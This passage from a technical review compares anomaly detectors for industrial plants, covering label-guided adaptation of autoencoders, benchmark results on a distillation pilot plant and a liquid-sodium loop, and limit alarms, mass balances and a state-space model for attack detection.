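| Data | Mean change with labels | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
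| GECCO, water treatment | +0.45 | +0.12 | +0.58 |
| PUMP, water treatment | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.41 |
| PSM, servers | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.25 |
| SWaT, water treatment | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| SMD, servers | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| MSL, spacecraft | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SMAP, spacecraft | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Genesis, machinery | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Daphnet, worn motion sensors | −0.09 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

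The last four rows account for 80 of the 90 combinations in which neither kind of update helped. In three of those data sets the updates made almost no difference, so "no clear gain" mostly means no effect. Serious harm was largely confined to Daphnet, which records the movements of people with Parkinson's disease. Results improved in every combination for all three water-treatment data sets, which is encouraging for plants, provided someone can identify the normal readings.

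The percentages in the first table are uncertain because the 180 combinations come from only nine families of data. Mao and colleagues estimate that the share of combinations in which neither update helped could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Results were similar for two other networks, USAD and an LSTM autoencoder, where neither update helped in 55% to 81% of combinations.

The team also tried selection and detrending rules modelled on M2N2 and CANDI, using one optimizer setting across 45 combinations. The basic rule produced a clear gain in 10 combinations, the M2N2-style version in 9, and the CANDI-style selection in 13. With CANDI's added modules included, the selection produced a clear gain in 7.

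Next, they used labels to correct the version with the modules in two ways. Removing every anomalous window from CANDI's selection rescued only one more combination, while training on all the normal windows, including those CANDI had not selected, rescued 18. In this test, leaving out normal windows did far more harm than including anomalous ones. That agrees with CANDI's good result on server 1-8, despite training on many anomalies there, and is what one would expect from a detector that learns mainly from readings it already recognises.

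### Why a lower error may not improve the ranking

In all 180 combinations, the label-guided updates lowered the reconstruction error on the normal readings they used, but detection became worse in 75 of them. The updates, like the original training, do nothing to keep the errors on faults high. For example, an update might lower a normal window's error from 2 to 1 and a fault's error from 3 to 0.8. The error on normal data has fallen as intended, but the fault now has a lower error than the normal window.

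Updating an autoencoder on new normal readings can make it general enough to miss a fault that it used to catch. Suppose the liquid in a vessel starts to form layers at low load, so the upper thermometer reads higher than the lower one. An autoencoder that adapts to this regime learns to reproduce the difference. If the upper thermometer later drifts upwards, the faulty readings show the same kind of difference, so the autoencoder may reproduce them too and miss the fault.

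Mao and colleagues examined the 15% of normal readings with the highest scores and the 30% of anomalous readings with the lowest, since these were the most likely to change places in the ranking. On PUMP, the updates sharply reduced the high normal scores and left the low anomalous scores mostly unchanged, so detection improved. On Daphnet, the updates lowered both groups of scores.

Across all combinations, detection tended to improve more when more pairs from these two groups were correctly ordered, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Within a single data set, the correlation was only about 0.1. The measure therefore helps explain why adaptation suits some kinds of data, but it is little use for choosing an optimizer. An operator would also need labelled faults to calculate it.

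### Continuous adaptation or supervised retraining

The alternative is to freeze the detector until an engineer confirms that normal operation has changed, then retrain it on readings the engineer has approved. Because the engineer can check the plant's records, a product change of five deviations is no harder to learn than a change of one.

The experiment by Mao and colleagues indirectly supports this. Their labels stood in for an engineer who knows which readings are normal, and with them the number of combinations that showed a clear gain rose from 27 to 90. A real engineer would make mistakes, but would also work with whole days of approved data instead of a small update after every 12 readings. Neither this experiment nor the one on CANDI included a detector that staff retrained after confirmed changes. Both compared adaptation with a model that was never updated, which is a weak baseline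 in a changing plant.

Supervised retraining is slow, and the monitor may raise hundreds of false alarms a day until the retraining is finished. It also takes skilled labour, which an operator with thousands of machines may not have. Adapting the detector as it runs is more attractive for such an operator, especially if the likely faults are sudden and the healthy changes are gradual. The results on the water-treatment data show that adaptation can help.

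Retraining on approved data can still produce a poor detector. When Koistinen and colleagues retrained their network on SWaT's normal data from 2017, the false-alarm rate recovered but attack detection did not. An engineer should therefore test every new version on known or artificial faults, including slow drifts, before installing it. The check for a stale reference can prompt an update, but it cannot show whether the change is in the plant or in a sensor.

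A frozen model with supervised retraining is the safer choice for a plant that records its load changes and maintenance. If the operator also wants adaptation, the frozen version should keep running beside the adapted one. In the drifting-sensor example, the frozen model's residual would be ten after eight hours and the adapted model's would be one, a gap large enough to justify sending someone to inspect the sensor.

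## Tests on real plants instead of simulators

Because companies seldom share their recordings, researchers spent three decades testing plant monitors mostly on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, and later also on testbeds such as SWaT, WADI and HAI. In 2026, two studies compared the simulator with a real plant, one using a small distillation plant and the other a liquid-sodium loop. Both found that detection was much worse on the real plant, but their results differ on whether deep networks do better than older methods.

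### New recordings of chemical plants

In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published the first collection of real chemical-process recordings for anomaly detection. It contains labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF and recordings from laboratory and pilot plants. BASF did not share every detail of its process. In *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026) note that the BASF data have far fewer descriptions and annotations than the academic recordings, which makes it harder to work out why a detector missed a fault.

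In *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*, Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues describe a pilot plant at the Technical University of Munich that has two distillation columns and records a reading every 30 seconds. The recordings cover 520 hours with plain water, 80 hours with a mixture of butanol and water, and 30 hours with OME, a fuel additive. Some faults occurred on their own, and the operators caused others, for example by partly closing a feed valve to imitate a clogged pipe, raising a thermostat by 10 degrees or loosening the pipes to a level sensor.

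The operators labelled three phases of each fault they deliberately caused: when the fault exists but does not yet show in the data, when it shows, and when the plant is recovering. This improves on SWaT's labels, some of which have the wrong start and end times. For natural faults, the team had to judge from the recordings what was abnormal, which is difficult because this plant's healthy readings also vary. The feed flow drifts because nothing regulates it. The level controllers make some flows oscillate, and the scales that measure other flows produce spikes.

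For *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues ran 119 experiments on a laboratory glass column that distils one batch at a time. They paired most faulty runs with a fault-free run for comparison. They report that detectors that had done excellently on the Tennessee Eastman simulator gave "only very poor results" on this column in preliminary tests, but they published no figures for those tests.

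### Thirty detectors on the distillation plant

In June 2026, Hartung and colleagues reported a comparison of 26 deep detectors and four classical ones on the simulator and on the pilot plant's three sets of recordings. They prepared all the data in the same way and allowed each method up to 24 hours of computing. The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant, and no method exceeded 0.718 with any of the three liquids. The comparison did not include the BASF process.

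The simulator was also a poor guide for choosing a detector. The recurrent forecaster LSTM-2S2-P ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator but had the highest average F1 on the plant, 0.590. Its rank on the plant varied from first with butanol and with water to 28th with OME. A recurrent variational autoencoder ranked first on the simulator and on the plant with OME, but 23rd with butanol.

The drop from 0.859 to 0.532 exaggerates the difference between simulator and plant, because faults are rarer in the plant's test data. An alarm that never switches off probably has an F1 of about 0.93 on the simulator, but it scores much lower on the plant:

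| Liquid (Hartung and colleagues) | Faulty test readings | F1 of an alarm that is always on | Average F1, 30 methods | Best deep method | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.588 |
| OME | 36% | 0.53 | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.666 |
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.463 |

The always-on column is calculated from single readings, whereas Hartung and colleagues score how well flagged stretches overlap with labelled ones. Their score penalises a flagged stretch that covers several faults, so an always-on alarm would probably score somewhat lower on it. Even so, the average detector hardly improves on such an alarm with butanol or water. Random scores would give an area under the precision–recall curve about equal to the share of faulty readings. The 30 methods averaged 0.376 with butanol and 0.216 with water, both slightly below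 that share, and 0.491 with OME, well above it.

The detectors' poor performance may be partly due to their training data. Hartung and colleagues state that anomalous readings make up 20% of the training data for water, 24% for butanol and 4% for OME, but Muraleedharan and colleagues describe the training runs as free of anomalies. If the detectors did train on faulty readings, this could explain much of their poor performance, since adding 1% of attack readings halved an LSTM autoencoder's F1 on SWaT. Scores were also best on OME, which had the cleanest training data by Hartung and colleagues' figures.

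Hartung and colleagues rule out labelling errors as an explanation because they know when each anomaly began and ended. Their argument is convincing for the faults that operators caused, but less so for natural faults, which someone had to find by eye.

### Gradual faults, noise and controllers

Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to three features of real plants: faults develop gradually, sensors are noisier, and controllers hide faults. They did not test the three separately, but simple calculations show how each could contribute to it.

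Faults on the simulator are usually sudden steps that last for the rest of the run, whereas faults in the pilot plant develop over roughly 10 to 60 minutes. Suppose a fault eventually moves a residual by five standard deviations and the alarm threshold is 3.09 standard deviations. If the residual jumps there at once, the monitor flags 97% of the faulty readings. If it climbs steadily over an hour, its mean takes 37 minutes to reach the threshold, and most of the readings before that count as missed.

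Noise is about 0.1% on the simulator and 0.5% to 2% on the plant, or 5 to 20 times as much. A fault that shifts a temperature by 1% is a change of ten standard deviations when the noise is 0.1%, but only one when it is 1%. Averaging 25 readings would raise that to five standard deviations if the noise were independent, but it takes over 12 minutes at one reading every 30 seconds. Averaging also doesn't remove the slow drift that this plant often shows in healthy operation.

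A controller hides a fault by moving its effect to another channel. In the butanol runs, a controller keeps the liquid level at the bottom of each column steady by changing the speed of the pump that removes the liquid. Suppose 5.0 kg of feed enters a column every hour, 2.0 kg leaves at the top and 3.0 kg at the bottom. A partial clog then cuts the feed to 4.5 kg an hour. Without control, the level would keep falling, but the controller slows the bottom pump to 2.5 kg an hour and the level settles slightly below its old value.

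The controller might need the level reading to drop by 0.03 mbar before it slows the pump enough to cut the bottom flow by 0.5 kg an hour. If the reading's noise is also 0.03 mbar, the level shifts by only one standard deviation. The change in bottom flow is easier to see, but if that flow normally drifts and oscillates with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg an hour, the change is only 2.5 standard deviations, still below a threshold of 3.09. A controller that also corrects lasting errors, like the one for the pressure at the top of the column, would return its variable to the setpoint, leaving no deviation to detect in that variable.

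Hartung and colleagues therefore advise including actuator channels, as MacGregor and Kourti did in 1995, and using windows as long as the plant's faults take to develop. For faults that develop over 10 to 60 minutes, this means windows of 20 to 120 readings. A longer window makes a slow fault easier to distinguish from noise but delays the alarm.

The results only partly fit these explanations. Hartung and colleagues report that faults develop more slowly with OME than with butanol, and that the noise and type of control are the same. Yet the detectors did better with OME, both in absolute terms and compared with an always-on alarm. Gradual faults must therefore matter less than some other difference between the two sets, possibly the faults in the training data.

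### A sodium loop with three false alarms a day

Blakely asked in October 2026 how many disturbances a detector can find at a false-positive rate that a control room could tolerate. The study used a real plant, a liquid-sodium test loop with 143 channels, and again the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Blakely set every threshold to flag 0.1% of normal readings, or about three false alarms a day.

Blakely altered some channels in recordings of normal operation, using software, to imitate attacks. This allowed the same nine kinds of disturbance to be used on both processes, except for two that need equipment the simulator lacks. Each disturbance has four levels of severity. Blakely reports results mainly at the second level, where values are often far from normal but always stay within the channel's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not detect them.

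The 11 detectors include four classical ones (Hotelling's T², PCA reconstruction, isolation forest and a change-point detector) and two neural ones (an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster). The other five look for broken correlations or causal links between channels. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best classical and the best neural detector flagged:

| Disturbance (Blakely) | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, sodium loop | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
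|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples shifted together | 1.00 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Sensors pinned to a fixed value | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Small setpoint changes, as an operator might make | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related channels shifted consistently | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Sensors growing noisier | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
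| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oscillation added to a flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the sodium loop, classical methods reached scores of 1.00 on seven of the nine disturbances, while neither neural detector exceeded about 0.12 on any. The neural detectors had done well on three of the simulator's seven disturbances, but their scores on those three fell to 0.10 or less on the loop.

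These figures make the classical methods look slightly too good, because each entry uses the family's best detector for that disturbance, chosen from four classical detectors or two neural ones. An operator doesn't know which disturbance to expect and would have to run all four classical detectors to match these results. If their false alarms never coincided, there would be about 12 a day instead of three.

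The figures also make the neural detectors look too weak, because they measure the share of altered readings flagged rather than the share of attacks noticed. An hour-long attack covers 120 readings, so a detector that scores every reading and flags 12% of the altered ones would raise about 14 alarms in that hour, compared with one false alarm every eight hours. An operator would probably notice that many. A detector that flags 1% or less is still weak, because it would raise only about one alarm in the same hour.

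Every detector missed replayed readings on both processes. These readings were normal when the sensor first recorded them, and in a plant at steady state they still fit the other channels an hour or a day later. Searching the archive for identical stretches of data could catch exact copies, because sensor noise almost never repeats exactly.

The change-point detector's score adds up how fast each channel is changing and how much it has varied recently. When Blakely pinned sensors to a fixed value, the score fell because this removed the noise that even healthy channels carry. The AUC was 0.44 to 0.45, so the detector ranked frozen sensors as slightly less suspicious than working ones. When related channels moved by a constant amount, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, because a constant shift doesn't change the differences between consecutive readings.

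Detectors that look at the level of each reading had no such trouble with pinned sensors, with an AUC of 1.00 for PCA and 0.99 for Hotelling's T². But Blakely's sensors froze far from their normal values. A sensor that freezes at an ordinary value would be much harder for these detectors to catch.

The autoencoder's AUC on the pinned sensors was 0.965, but neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the altered readings within the alarm budget. (Blakely does not state the severity level for the AUC, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.) A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most altered readings within the budget. Suppose it flags 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its recall then rises linearly to 100% at a false-positive rate of 7.6%. The area under this curve is 0.965, but the operator would have to accept about 219 false alarms a day to catch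 every altered reading. Most of the area comes from thresholds that produce at least that many false alarms.

Blakely found that the detectors' ranking carried over from simulator to loop better than their detection rates did. The rank correlation was 0.75 for AUC and 0.65 at the 0.1% budget, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The evidence is weak, because there were only 11 detectors and the correlation was no longer statistically significant at the second severity level alone.

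None of the disturbances was designed to evade a particular detector, so the detection rates do not apply to attackers who know which detector the plant uses.

### Deep networks against classical methods

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep methods outperform classical ones on real data, the opposite of Blakely's result. In their main comparison, the best deep method had an average F1 of 0.624, and the best classical method had 0.562.

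The comparison favors the deep methods, because 0.624 averages the highest deep score for each liquid, which came from one network for butanol and water and another for OME, while 0.562 is the average for a single classical method, WMD-AD. Choosing the best classical method for each liquid raises the classical average to 0.572, because PCA did better with water. If a single deep method is used for all three liquids, the deep average falls to 0.590. There were also 26 deep methods and only four classical ones, so the highest deep score would probably be higher by chance even if all the methods performed similarly.

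No deep method beat the best classical one with all three liquids. The five that beat it with butanol all did worse than it with OME. Of the six types of method, the classical ones had the highest average area under the precision–recall curve (0.384), and WMD-AD tied for first among all 30 methods on this measure. In the pilot plant, some deep networks did slightly better than the best classical method with some liquids, but an engineer can't reliably tell from these results which one to pick in advance.

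The two studies also measured different things:

| | Hartung and colleagues | Blakely |
|---|---|---|
| Real plant | Pilot distillation plant | Sodium test loop |
| Faults | Natural or caused by operators | Changes to normal recordings, made in software |
| Do controllers react to the fault? | Yes | No |
| Score | F1, with no fixed false-positive rate | Share of altered readings flagged at 0.1% false positives |
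| Tuning | Settings chosen for each method and data set | One setting per detector for both processes |
| Operation | Steady, with start-ups removed | Steady in 96.4% of segments |
| Normal test data | Separate runs | Part of the training period |

The choice of score could explain much of the disagreement. With butanol, where 41% of test readings are faulty, an ordinary F1 of 0.624 could come from a detector that finds 45% of the faulty readings with almost no false alarms, or from one that finds all of them but also flags 84% of normal readings. Only the first would stay within Blakely's alarm budget, and F1 alone does not show which kind of detector the best deep methods are.

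Lack of tuning is probably the biggest handicap for Blakely's autoencoder. It compressed the loop's 143 channels into four numbers, which may well be too few, and Blakely never tried another size. PCA, by contrast, could keep as many directions as it needed to retain 95% of the variance. The autoencoder's results also varied between random starts. Blakely acknowledges that the detectors might do better with tuning for each process, so the result is much better evidence against untuned networks than against autoencoders in general.

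Blakely's disturbances are also easier to detect in one respect. Blakely added them to finished recordings, so the controllers never responded, and effects on regulated channels stayed there instead of moving to an actuator. Blakely notes that this could also make detection harder, since a controller's response would have given the detector another sign of the disturbance.

Blakely's test windows lay inside the training period, so each model was compared with normal readings it had already learned. This hides the false alarms that a later change in the plant would cause. The overlap is unlikely to explain the neural detectors' poor scores, because a flexible network can fit its training data more closely than PCA and should benefit at least as much. Blakely did not measure this effect, or test whether the thresholds behind the classical methods' perfect scores would still hold a month later.

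Both plants ran at steady state, so this does not explain why the studies disagree. It does limit what either study can show, because a network can add little to PCA near a single operating point. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse in favor of networks in plants that often start up, shut down or change products, but the sodium loop's record contains no start-ups or shutdowns to test this.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* provides the best evidence for that expectation. Autoencoders far outscored isolation forest, which had an F1 of only 0.12. The data come from 118 production machines of the same type, which work in several stages that vary in order and length. The best autoencoder used convolutions over time, which can recognise a stage wherever it occurs in the recording.

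Isolation forest received only summary statistics for each complete run, while the autoencoders received the sequence itself, so the forest could not detect stages in the wrong order. The forest's threshold was also badly placed. Since 22 of the 46 test runs were anomalous, an alarm that was always on would have had an F1 of 0.65. The team chose the autoencoder thresholds that worked best on the labelled test runs, and they describe the results as a best case. With only 24 normal runs, a single false alarm is a rate of 4%, so the test is too small to measure how these autoencoders would perform at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

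### Limit alarms and process equations

Most plants already have limit alarms, which compare each channel with a fixed high and low value. Blakely tested one on the sodium loop, and it raised no false alarms. It detected nothing at the two milder levels of severity, because those disturbances were designed to stay within the limits. On the pinned sensors, it detected 67% of altered readings at the third level and 83% at the fourth. It missed most other disturbances even at the fourth level, where its median detection rate was 11%.

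A limit alarm is therefore useful alongside a learned monitor but a poor replacement for one. It catches the overheated vessel whose readings an autoencoder reproduces perfectly, and slow faults that an adaptive monitor adapts to. In the earlier example of a sensor drifting by 0.01 standard deviations per reading, a moving average kept the residual near one, but the sensor would reach a fixed limit of six standard deviations after about 600 readings, or five hours.

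Process equations offer another check. At steady state, as much liquid must leave a distillation column as enters it, so the feed minus the two outgoing flows should be zero. With flows of 5.0, 2.0 and 3.0 kg an hour and 1% noise on each, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.06 kg an hour. A leak of 0.3 kg an hour shifts it by nearly five standard deviations, although each flow may look normal.

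The balance holds at any load, including loads that no training recording covers. But it also holds during many faults. When the clog cut the feed to 4.5 and the controller cut the bottom flow to 2.5, the difference was still zero. If the limit alarms are set at 40% and 120% of each normal flow, the three kinds of monitor respond as follows:

| Event | Limit alarm | Mass balance | Learned monitor |
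|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 0.3 kg an hour | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm, if it has learned the balance closely enough |
| Partial clog in the feed pipe | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if these flows are normally steady |
| All flows 40% too high | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm from a density model; reconstruction error may miss it |
| Healthy move to half load | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm likely if the training data lack this load |

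A full set of equations can predict much more than a single balance. Werner and colleagues built a simulator of the laboratory batch column from balances of mass and energy. They fitted a few of its parameters to one experiment, then predicted the other experiments from their starting mixtures and operating settings. They report good agreement and have published simulated counterparts for 115 of the 119 experiments. They have not yet tested the simulator as a monitor. Its main advantage for monitoring is that it can predict a healthy run for a mixture the plant has never processed, which a network trained only on old runs can't be relied on to do.

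The simulator cannot reproduce foaming or faulty sensors, so it covers only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies. This limits its use for generating examples of faults more than its use for detecting them. A monitor only needs to predict healthy operation, and foaming would appear as a difference between prediction and measurement if that difference were larger than the simulator's usual error. Healthy behaviour that the equations leave out is a bigger problem for detection. For example, the model assumes a single liquid phase, so a mixture that separates into two layers could cause false alarms.

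Writing such equations for a large plant is slow, and experts had failed to derive a full model of SWaT before GeCo fitted equations to its data automatically. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, also learn a model from normal data, but theirs tracks the plant's internal state. It is a set of linear equations with 12 state variables for SWaT and 25 for WADI. At each step, a Kalman filter uses the model to predict the next readings from the state and the control commands, then corrects the state using the prediction errors.

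The monitor uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the mean and covariance of the last 60 prediction errors with those from normal operation. It can detect when errors in different channels become correlated, even if each error stays small. Unlike a squared error, the divergence also rises when the errors become unusually small, so it could in principle detect a channel whose signal has become unusually steady, although Kreso and colleagues did not test this.

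| Method (Kreso and colleagues) | F1 on SWaT | F1 on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.651 | 0.395 |
| USAD | 0.795 | 0.542 |
| TranAD | 0.825 | 0.602 |
| State-space model | 0.832 | 0.615 |

The linear model outperforms TranAD, a much larger network, by too little to matter much, but it takes 0.12 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, compared with 75 for TranAD. Its lead over PCA is less certain than it looks, since Kravchik and Shabtai got scores about as high from PCA on SWaT. Kreso and colleagues set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate Blakely allows, so their results do not show how many attacks the model would catch at three false alarms a day.
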